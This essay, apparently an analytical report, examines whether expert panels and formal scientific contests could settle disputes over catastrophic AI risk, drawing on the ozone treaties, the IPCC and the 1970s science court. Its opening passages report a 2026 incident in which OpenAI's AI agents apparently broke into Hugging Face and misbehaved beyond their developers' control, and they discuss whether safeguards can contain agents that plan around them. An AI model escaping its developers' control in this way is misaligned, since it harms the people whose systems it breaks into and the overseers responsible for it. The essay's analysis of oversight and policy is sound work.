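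Confidence grew among people who already held the catastrophic view. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes once-theoretical arguments as "now being borne out by reality". In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer says they already believed that AI companies could not regulate themselves and now feel "much more confident" about it.

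Other critics blamed the way people told the story. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI has since 2019 advertised its power by stressing danger. That may explain the tone of the company's first statement, which called the incident "unprecedented" and emphasized the models' abilities. But it doesn't explain the incident itself, which Hugging Face made public first and which turned out to be much larger and more embarrassing than OpenAI's early account suggested. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to a popular account that described agents as "brave comrades" who sacrificed themselves. She argued that this language distracts from the people at OpenAI, who had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act.

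The two sides agreed more than usual about responsibility. In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an industry critic who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and said she would have expected someone to go to prison. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, compared the incident to a chemical spill, after which people would demand accountability instead of admiring the chemical. Hugging Face's own researchers had reached a similar position without appealing to extinction. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over to AI agents.

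The most informative change of view came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity. This is a significant concession because whether serious harm can begin before deployment was one of their clearest disagreements with people who hold the catastrophic view.

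But they did not change sides. They still see the incidents as mainly a failure of security, and they expect more benefit from controls around AI systems than from further work on the systems' goals. They also count the episode as evidence for their theory, because the agents' bad behaviour became obvious while the agents were still far from capable of serious harm.

Others changed what they were willing to discuss. A columnist in DT Next's *Loss of control* had met Nate Soares in May but decided that writing about AI as an existential threat would be premature, or even scaremongering, and wrote about it only after the break-in. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Many of them may have been worried for years. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's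 *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, thought the letter would make a slowdown respectable to discuss.

Columns and blog posts are a poor sample of opinion because they mostly leave out people who quietly change their minds. Still, nobody quoted here switched sides.

### Evidence that comes too late or goes out of date

The evidence dilemma would remain even if everyone were open-minded, because nobody can have the strongest evidence for or against the catastrophic view in advance. That evidence would be either a catastrophe or many years with very capable AI and no disaster.

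Both sides expect much the same early events. If AI is a normal technology, it will sometimes fail, and people will learn from the failures. If it is heading for catastrophe, the early failures will probably still be small. So when the agents at Hugging Face did little damage, Narayanan and Kapoor could see a society with time to respond, and 80,000 Hours could see a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to test their view by whether companies now make meaningful changes, but a company could make such changes and still lose control of a later, more capable model.

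Evidence can become outdated soon after it is published. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July, when the agents had been misbehaving for weeks without the public knowing. The report used laboratory tests to support its claim that AI systems sometimes break safety instructions. Within three weeks, a much larger example had emerged from outside the laboratory. The panel had warned that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", and it issued the September brief unedited, planning to update it later. That made the brief timely but gave outside experts less opportunity to check it.

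Rapid change also gives both sides an excuse to ignore results they dislike. People with the catastrophic view can say that a reassuring test used a weaker model than the ones companies are now building, and people with the dismissive view can say that a company has since fixed the fault behind an alarming test. Both objections are often correct, so a carefully reviewed study may persuade fewer people than it should.

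First impressions of the break-in persisted even after the facts behind them were corrected. In October the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that alarmed commentators had accepted the industry's story before the facts were known, and that the damage was already done. He was right that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly. But later evidence corrected the early story in both directions, since METR also found hundreds of attackers where people had thought there were one or two.

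### Who has to prove what?

Governments have to decide what to do while the evidence is unclear, and their decisions depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For many other products, a regulator must show that there is a problem before taking the product off the market. Many people with the catastrophic view want the first rule for advanced AI, so that a company may not build a system until it can show that it is safe.

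Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the burden on those who want drastic restrictions. A 2024 essay in *At a glance*, the list of their own essays, calls existential risk probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy". They do want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but it would still let them build first and pay damages afterwards. That would do little to reassure someone who fears a disaster with no survivors to compensate.

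The same unclear evidence therefore supports opposite policies. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to stop if developers must prove safety, but a reason to fix the security and carry on if critics must prove danger. A scientific panel can decline to choose between these rules, as the UN panel did, but a government has to either let a company train its next model or prevent it.

People's values affect how probable a catastrophe must be before they should act to prevent it. Suppose a precaution would do harm C and prevent a catastrophe that would do harm L. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than C divided by L. Someone who considers the catastrophe 1,000 times worse than the precaution should act at any probability above 0.1%. Someone who considers it 20 times worse, perhaps because they think the precaution would delay cures that AI would find,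 should act only above 5%.

If the sceptic who moved from 0.12% to 1.2% has a threshold of 1%, the new evidence is enough to justify the precaution. The sceptic and the concerned person now support the same policy, even though their estimates are 50 percentage points further apart than before. If the threshold is 5%, the evidence doesn't change what the sceptic wants done. Two people with identical estimates but different thresholds would also disagree, and no further research on AI could reconcile them.

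Governments differ in similar ways. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* notes that countries vary in how much AI they use, and so in their exposure to its risks, and that countries keen on innovation may tolerate more risk. The point about exposure applies better to discrimination or job losses than to extinction, which would also affect countries that use little AI, while the point about tolerance applies to all of these harms. Governments can still sometimes agree on a principle without agreeing on how likely a risk is. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

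### Can more science make a dispute worse?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research can prolong a political dispute. Nature is complicated enough for good scientists to produce different bodies of sound evidence, and each side can pick the one that suits it. Scientists' disciplines also affect their conclusions. When genes from engineered maize turned up in Mexican farmers' crops, ecologists tended to see a threat and plant geneticists tended not to. Sarewitz thought that people in such disputes should argue openly about their values and agree on goals before asking scientists how to achieve them. Otherwise they use each new study to continue an argument about values while pretending to argue about facts.

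Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI safety researchers mostly saw the Hugging Face break-in as a crisis in giving AI the right goals, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw it as a case of companies neglecting basic precautions. Each group had expertise in the problem it saw. In August, OpenAI and METR published nearly 130 pages of reports, and each group found support for its view in them.

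Lead in petrol is an exception to Sarewitz's argument. American companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and for decades the industry maintained that it did the public no harm. In the mid-1970s petrol stations started to sell unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. In a national health survey, average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in the use of lead in petrol. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits on lead, but its Environmental Protection Agency instead cut the amount allowed in leaded petrol by about 90% by 1986.

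The blood survey was persuasive because the two sides' theories predicted different results. If petrol had been a minor source of lead, blood lead levels would hardly have changed. Nobody defended lead in children's blood, so the remaining argument was about costs, which the agency could estimate. Sarewitz could reply that the dispute had already lasted half a century, and that the industry had paid for much of the early research. But a measurement did eventually change the policy, without officials first having to settle their differences over regulation.

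No such measurement exists for the risk of extinction. There could be one for the narrower question of whether good security can contain AI agents as they become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they are cautiously optimistic that better methods can keep up if companies invest in them. The UN panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Evaluators could test each new generation of models against the best available defences and publish how often the agents got out. The break-in did not test this, because OpenAI had not put those defences in place.

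## Did expert assessments end the disputes over ozone and climate?

People who propose an international panel on AI usually have ozone or climate change in mind. In both cases scientists warned of a global danger, an industry objected, and experts from many countries reviewed the evidence. The argument over ozone largely ended within 16 years. Almost every government has accepted the basic science of climate change, but emissions have kept rising, and American voters are more divided on the issue than they were in the 1990s.

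### One ozone assessment instead of several

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could reach the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. The argument that followed, described in *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright 2005), resembles the present one over AI. Environmental groups wanted limits before the research was complete, while the CFC industry, worth about $8 billion and led by DuPont, wanted to wait. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where substitutes were easy to find, but did not restrict other uses.

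Several countries then ran their own ozone assessments. Robert Watson, who managed this research at NASA, found that policymakers spent more time on the reports' differences than on their similarities, even when the reports reached the same conclusion. So he set out to replace them with a single joint assessment. He persuaded other American agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and later a West German agency to sponsor it, and held about 30 workshops with 150 scientists from 11 countries. He invited some people who had little to contribute, hoping they would stimulate interest at home, and so, in David Cash's terms, gave up a little expertise to gain legitimacy.

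The joint assessment, dated 1985 and published in January 1986, predicted that the world would lose 5–8% of its ozone by the end of the 21st century. According to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual loss of 5–9% in 1982. The new assessment hardly changed the estimate, but officials in other countries could no longer dismiss it as American research.

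### A hole that the models had missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone above their station disappeared every spring. NASA's satellites had recorded the same losses, but its scientists had assumed the readings were errors because their models predicted a slow decline. NASA then produced colour images of a hole the size of the continental United States, and television news showed them repeatedly.

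Nobody knew whether chemicals or unusual weather had caused the ozone hole. In 1986 Susan Solomon led the first expedition to find out, and from Antarctica she told reporters that her team suspected a chemical process. Scientists who favoured the weather explanation objected in a special issue of a journal that November. In September 1987, without waiting for the scientists to agree, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that the hole had been an anomaly that didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes, though he still called the treaty strong (Benedick 2005). The delegates agreed to revise the treaty if new evidence justified it.

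The evidence came a month later, from a second expedition that had flown a converted spy plane through the hole 13 miles up. The plane's instruments showed that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide, a product of CFCs, rose. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, also places major changes in scientific understanding after the treaty.

Two NASA scientists contradicted each other before Congress. Donald Heath said that satellites showed a 4% global loss of ozone in seven years, and Watson said the evidence didn't support this. To check, Watson set up the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of about 100 scientists. Its members included Rowland, who had helped start the dispute, and Mack McFarland, a scientist at DuPont. In March 1988 the panel announced that Heath's instrument had deteriorated in orbit, so his figure was unreliable. But ground stations showed a real loss of 1.7–3% over the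 Northern Hemisphere, where most people live.

That month DuPont's chairman had refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the panel's announcement, the company said it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

### Measurements, substitutes and assessments

Measurements probably influenced the ozone treaties more than expert assessments did, although NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, lists the assessments beside the treaties they informed. The joint assessment had forecast a modest loss of ozone over a century and included little about the ozone hole. Without Farman's readings and the flights that explained them, governments would have had a much weaker case for a complete ban.

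Substitutes made it easier for the industry to accept regulation. In June 1986 CFC manufacturers said that safe substitutes might be possible at a high enough price, and in September DuPont called for limits on world production. The substitutes weren't cheap at first, but limits would raise the price of CFCs, and CFC manufacturers were well placed to sell the replacements. The prospect of regulation also led manufacturers to develop substitutes. They had lost interest in them in the early 1980s, when President Reagan's officials opposed regulation, and worked hard on them again once a treaty looked likely.

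The assessments mainly helped by turning measurements into findings that opponents accepted. DuPont's reversal is the clearest example. No new substitute appeared in those three weeks, so the Trends Panel's finding is the most likely reason DuPont reversed when it did, although existing substitutes made the reversal feasible. In September 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The next assessment, which the UN's environment programme summarised for governments (UNEP, 1989), found that chemicals, mostly man-made, were primarily responsible for the ozone hole.

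In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. They relied on separate panels for the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, so a government could learn what a ban would cost without asking atmospheric chemists. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) brings together the panels' first decade of work. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty covers.

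### How the IPCC writes a report

Climate scientists met at Villach in Austria in 1980 and 1985 to discuss evidence that people were warming the planet. The OECD article *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* recounts that these meetings helped lead to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Two UN agencies founded the panel in 1988. According to Lambright, the founders modeled it on the Ozone Trends Panel. But they put governments in charge, whereas Watson had run the ozone panel himself.

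Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a guide for people planning a panel on drug-resistant infections, describes the procedure:

1. The 195 member governments decide to commission a report, approve its outline and elect a bureau of experts to lead the work.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them for expertise, region and gender. Two people lead each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC doesn't pay them.
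3. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second.
4. Governments approve the summary line by line, in a meeting with the authors.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who received about 78,000 review comments. The IPCC publishes such comments with the authors' replies. One French reviewer thought that parts of the first chapter might look "a little bit too definitive", and the authors revised the chapter's summary. A reader who suspects that the authors ignored criticism can therefore check how they responded.

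Line-by-line approval has a similar purpose for governments. Officials who have argued over a sentence and accepted it can't easily dismiss it later, and Hughes notes that reviewing the drafts also teaches them the science. The cost is that the IPCC works by consensus and has to accommodate any strongly held objection. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income from the summary on cutting emissions. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't make governments keep an awkward chart. (The UN's AI panel has no such approval step.)

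IPCC authors also use fixed terms for probabilities, most of which Carbon Brief's *IPCC* reproduces. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Extremely likely", which the IPCC added later, means at least 95%. "Unlikely" means at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors can also rate their confidence in a finding or, as the IPCC explained in its 2021 summary, state it as a fact.

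The IPCC's likelihood scale is more informative than the International AI Safety Report's "some experts", but an AI panel would have to adapt it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction were 20% and 0.12%, which the IPCC's scale would label "unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". The word "unlikely" might reassure a minister, although a one-in-five chance of extinction would be terrifying, so a panel would do better to print the numbers for outcomes this bad.

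### From "not likely" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's statements about the human role in warming became much stronger over 31 years. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) collects several of them.

| Report | What the IPCC said about human influence | Probability implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more" | None given |
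| 1995 | Evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the past 50 years' warming | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most warming since mid-century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence "extremely likely" the dominant cause since mid-century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

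The last two rows aren't quite comparable, because the 2021 sentence leaves out how much of the warming humans caused. Still, the trend is clear, and it followed the evidence. The planet kept warming, in a pattern that fitted greenhouse gases better than rival explanations. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, which is what instruments show. As with lead in petrol, the competing theories predicted different measurements.

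The IPCC took three decades to become certain that humans were warming the climate, partly because the need for consensus makes it cautious. That was slow even for climate policy. If an AI panel took as long, the systems it assessed would probably no longer be in use.

### Attacks on the IPCC, and a review of its rules

The 1995 sentence caused trouble before it was final. Governments met in Madrid that November to approve the summary, and Hughes reports that observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to slow the proceedings. At the time, both business and environmental groups could speak during line-by-line approval, but the IPCC later restricted this.

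The attack continued after the meeting. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter on human influence, revised it in response to comments from governments and reviewers. In a June 1996 Wall Street Journal article, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review by removing expressions of doubt. Santer and his co-authors replied that the rules required them to respond to comments and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. They had the better case, but the IPCC didn't yet put review comments online, so most readers had to decide whom to trust.

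In November 2009 hackers released more than 1,000 emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. In one from 2004, Phil Jones, who ran the research unit, wrote that he and a colleague would somehow keep two papers out of the next IPCC report. The report still discussed both papers. Several inquiries found no evidence that the researchers had falsified data, though one criticised them for a lack of openness. The emails gave people a reason to doubt that critics got a fair hearing, even though they contained nothing new about the climate.

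Weeks later the IPCC had to correct a real mistake. A chapter in its 2007 report had said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, at first dismissed an Indian study that contradicted it as "voodoo science", but the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. The summary that governments had approved line by line did not contain the error.

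The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council called the assessment process successful overall, but recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, clearer treatment of uncertainty, stricter checks on material that hadn't been peer reviewed, and a limit of one assessment for each chair. In 2011, 23 years after its founding, the IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy and its first procedure for correcting errors, and created an executive committee to handle problems between plenary meetings. Because the council reviewed only procedures, it was possible to admit faults without reopening the dispute over whether humans were warming the planet. Someone could review the AI panels' procedures in the same way.

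### Scientists, governments and voters

Scientists needed the IPCC's verdict least. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed literature now supports the conclusion that human activity is changing the climate. The IPCC's reviews may have shown researchers what other fields had found, but most researchers would presumably have reached the same conclusion from the evidence, and it's hard to tell how much the reviews added. Scientists who agree about the cause can also still disagree about how bad things are. In a survey of IPCC authors, 88% called climate change a crisis and the rest did not.

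The IPCC had more success with governments. Its 1990 report gave them a common starting point for the UN climate treaty of 1992. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton, a longtime IPCC author, said in E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* that it had been "singularly successful" in winning the trust of all governments, which could then negotiate from the science. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments can accept everything the IPCC says about the cause of climate change and still disagree about who should pay, or whether to act at all.

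Governments can also fight over the assessment itself. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time since 2024 to agree when to publish the next three main reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Small island states, the least developed countries and many rich ones want all three by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on emissions. A report that comes too late for the negotiations can be credible and legitimate but no longer relevant to them. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China are among those that want more time, and argue that haste would harm the science and make it harder for poorer countries to take part. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable again, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse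 over its report timeline continues* (2026).

The United States had left by then. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 7 January, lists the IPCC among 66 bodies he considered contrary to American interests. In practice the government had already stopped taking part. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC plenary for the first time since 1988, and NASA ended its contract to support the working group on cutting emissions. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

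American scientists are still taking part in the IPCC. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the next reports, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel. But the US government has given up its say over the wording of the summaries. The IPCC can therefore survive the loss of its largest donor, but some 35 years of line-by-line approval didn't stop a new administration from withdrawing.

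The IPCC's increasingly certain assessments did not prevent American voters from splitting over climate change. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so, and by 2021 the figures were about eight in ten and three in ten. The assessments may not have caused the split. Politicians in the two parties had taken opposite sides on climate treaties, and many voters follow their party. Most people also hear about the reports second-hand, and the IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* notes that American network news usually treated climate change as a political story.

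### What happens when people hear about the consensus?

The 27-country experiment tested the more direct approach of telling people how many climate scientists agree. The researchers recruited 10,527 people, largely through social media, and assigned them to three groups. One read an unrelated control message. Another read that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The third read this and also that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. Beforehand, participants on average put the scientific consensus at 85%, and 72% of them guessed too low.

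The researchers reported the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
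| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message substantially corrected people's impressions of what scientists think but changed their own beliefs much less. Support for action rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from no effect. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to people's worry or support for action.

The message didn't provoke a backlash on the right. People with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because their first guesses were lower. This should reassure anyone who fears that expert statements only harden opposition. But the participants answered right after reading a single message, and they were younger, better educated and more liberal than the general public. Only 362 of them were American.

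AI has no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. Anyone truthfully summarizing expert opinion on extinction would have to say that experts disagree, or that the median expert gives it a small probability, and the experiment didn't test whether people find that persuasive. It does suggest that if a panel on AI reached agreement, people might learn what the experts think without changing what they want governments to do.

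### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

*Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* gives the opposite warning. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published it after the Bletchley summit, when the British government's plans had revived talk of an IPCC for AI. The paper repeats criticisms that the climate panel's reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill the author teams with people who share their politics. It also warns that companies could end up needing an AI panel's approval before selling their models.

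The charge of pessimism can be partly tested. In 1990 the IPCC predicted that the world would warm by about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. It has warmed by about 0.2°C a decade. Some of the difference is because emissions didn't follow that path. For example, the Montreal Protocol cut emissions of CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The forecast was somewhat high, but in the same report the IPCC said that clear detection of human influence was probably at least a decade away, which an alarmist panel would have been unlikely to say.

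The IPCC's procedure also makes it hard for one political camp to control its reports. Oil exporters and small island states both have to accept the summary, so governments that object to a strong claim can challenge it before publication. Neither the IPCC nor either of the international AI assessments has the power to approve products or regulate anything else.

The complaint about conformity is harder to dismiss, because a panel that values agreement can discourage someone who notices something early. Phil Jones wanted to keep papers out, though he failed. Watson, who produced the most successful assessments in this history, believed that scientists had to present a united front to influence policymakers. Heath told American regulators in 1981 that satellites showed a 1% loss of ozone, but he met so much opposition that he let the matter drop. He turned out to be partly right about the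 Northern Hemisphere.

For climate change, the best defence of pressing experts to agree is that the evidence kept accumulating and the majority was right. Nobody can yet say that about AI, and a panel that pressed AI experts to agree now might silence either side's best argument. That risk is a reason to publish review comments and record dissent, as the IPCC's rules allow, and to avoid summarising a divided field in one sentence. It is a weaker reason to have no panel, because governments would still make decisions about AI, but on the advice of lobbyists and favourite experts.

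### What does AI share with ozone and climate?

| | Ozone | Climate | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Ozone loss, from the 1980s | Temperatures, since the 1800s | Incidents and tests, with disputed meaning |
| Forecasting | Models that missed the hole | Models with a long record | No widely accepted method |
| Main sources of the danger | A few chemical companies | Most of the economy | A few leading AI companies |
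| Who holds the evidence | Mostly public agencies | Mostly public agencies | Mostly companies |
| Alternatives | Available within years | Available for many uses | None with the same range of uses |

AI resembles the ozone case most in the structure of its industry. A few companies build the most capable models, and the United States leads, as it did in CFCs. Some AI companies have also asked for limits, as DuPont did in 1986. A panel that persuaded a few chief executives and two governments could therefore change a great deal. AI shares a broader difficulty with the climate case. Like fossil fuels, it is useful almost everywhere, so restrictions would have large costs and countries would disagree about who should bear them.

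Public agencies could measure ozone and the climate without industry's permission. AI companies hold most of the data on their systems and employ many of the people who could interpret it. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, according to the OECD article. Velasco and colleagues conclude that a panel on AI will need faster reports and a mix of expertise that traditional panels haven't fully developed. The Trends Panel reached an unwelcome finding with an industry scientist among its members, but it could check satellite data against ground stations.

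The Montreal Protocol may be the most useful precedent for the evidence dilemma. Governments agreed to halve CFC production on incomplete evidence, scheduled a review, and tightened the limits when the science became clearer. They could do this because ozone loss was gradual and largely reversible, so there was time to correct a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect AI to allow the same kind of correction, but people who hold the catastrophic view fear that it won't.

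DuPont also had something else to sell. A company that gave up general-purpose AI could still offer narrower tools, such as weather-forecasting models, but these can't do the same range of work. Safer designs like those Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing would be a closer substitute if they worked as well and cost about the same. Until such a substitute exists, a panel that convinced an AI company of the danger would be asking it to abandon its main product.

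## Have formal contests between opposing scientists settled disputes?

In the ozone and climate assessments, scientists worked towards a text they could all accept. In a formal contest, opposing experts argue under agreed rules, while other people judge the arguments or read the record. Americans have tried or proposed such contests several times since the 1960s, first for new technology in general and later for climate change.

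### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in 1967. Governments often had to make what he called mixed decisions, which combine a scientific question with a moral or political one, before scientists agreed on the science. They usually consulted an advisory committee. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, explains that Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little accountability to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination. Journalists called the plan a "science court", a name he never liked.

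A White House task force with Kantrowitz as chairman worked out a procedure in 1976:

1. Advocates for each side list the facts on which their case depends, without saying what the government should do.
2. Each side accepts or challenges the other's claims. The accepted claims become a list of agreed facts.
3. The advocates argue over the remaining claims in public and cross-examine each other, under a neutral referee.
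4. A panel of judges gives an opinion on each disputed claim, or says that there is too little evidence for one.

The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had not taken part in it. They could rule on how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, for example, but not on how many cancers people should accept in return for electricity.

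About 250 people debated the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Some critics doubted that anyone could find judges without opinions of their own, and others feared that an official verdict would discourage later dissent. The physicist Barry Casper objected that choosing which questions to ask is itself a political decision, much as Emily Bender now objects to the question about extinction. The White House lost interest after Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president.

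### Minnesota's power line

The best chance for a full trial of the science court came in Minnesota, where two electricity co-operatives were building a high-voltage line from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota. The line would cross farmland on towers about 180 feet high, in some places running diagonally through fields. Farmers objected to the towers, doubted that anyone needed so much power, and worried about their health. According to MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy*, a state agency rejected the health claims after public hearings, and the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed construction in September 1977. The governor, Rudy Perpich, wanted a science court to examine health and safety.

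According to Helland's (1978) *Chronology of Power Line Controversy*, a memo for state legislators, opponents of the line told Perpich on 19 November that they would take part even if construction continued. The co-operatives refused on 30 November but had agreed by 19 December. The next day the opponents decided not to support a court unless construction stopped, so by this account both sides were willing for about one day. The opponents didn't come to the meeting that the governor's office held on 17 January to start choosing people to manage the case.

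Alice Tripp, a protesting farmer, thought the offer was bad. In *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980), she writes that the court would have had no legal power, and that farmers would have had to stop protesting while the co-operatives went on building. The line would have been finished before the court reached its findings. She blames the co-operatives for refusing to pause, but omits that some opponents had briefly dropped their demand for a pause. Still, she was right that a finding would be of little use to the farmers once the towers were built.

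The court would also have ignored much of what the farmers were arguing about. Rain, an environmental magazine, reported that more than 6,500 people gathered in the spring of 1978 to demand that the court also consider whether the power was needed. That was partly a factual question about future demand for electricity, so Kantrowitz's rules didn't require the governor to leave it out. The governor's choice of question had favoured one side, as Casper had warned. The line began operating in August 1979, and by 1983 vandals had toppled sixteen of its towers.

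Kantrowitz could fairly say that nobody had tested his idea in Minnesota. In *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, Banks (1980) concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions that divide scientists, but not once a dispute has spread to the public. The two successes that Kantrowitz claimed fit this conclusion. He said that the threat of a science court had led professional societies to change their advice on routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that American energy officials had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

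### A list of claims instead of a verdict

Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, tried the first steps of the procedure in a similar dispute in New York State. Two scientists, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, argued that fields from high-voltage power lines could harm people. They and their opponents had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Mazur asked the two men for a list of their factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally thought it much improved.

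Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, reports that one side had misunderstood the other's position, and that some disagreements disappeared when people made their statements more precise or less extreme. A list of claims like the one Mazur collected in New York could have helped in Minnesota too. Tripp cited Marino's research as evidence of danger, but the New York claims were about alternating current, and Minnesota's line carried direct current, which raises different health questions.

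After several small trials, Mazur decided that a science court didn't need judges. The claims still in dispute were always ones that nobody had the data to settle, so a judge could only declare them unsettled. He would have kept only a referee to help the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI worked roughly this way. Mazur supported science courts, however, and most of the trials took place in universities, where less was at stake.

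He also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. The Minnesota co-operatives, for example, had won in the state's highest court two months before they refused to take part. If the pattern holds for AI, people who want strict limits will be keener on a contest than American officials who oppose those limits, since the officials already have most of the power over policy.

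### Four contests over climate change

In climate science, the people who organised or proposed contests kept the idea of confronting the accepted view but dropped many of Kantrowitz's rules.

| Contest | Who chose the participants | What people agreed beforehand | Who changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth, 2010–2012 | Its founder, a critic of earlier temperature records | A prominent sceptic promised to accept the result | The founder, but not that sceptic |
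| American Physical Society workshop, 2014 | The chairman of the society's review | The scope of the review | Apparently none of the six experts, but the chairman grew more doubtful |
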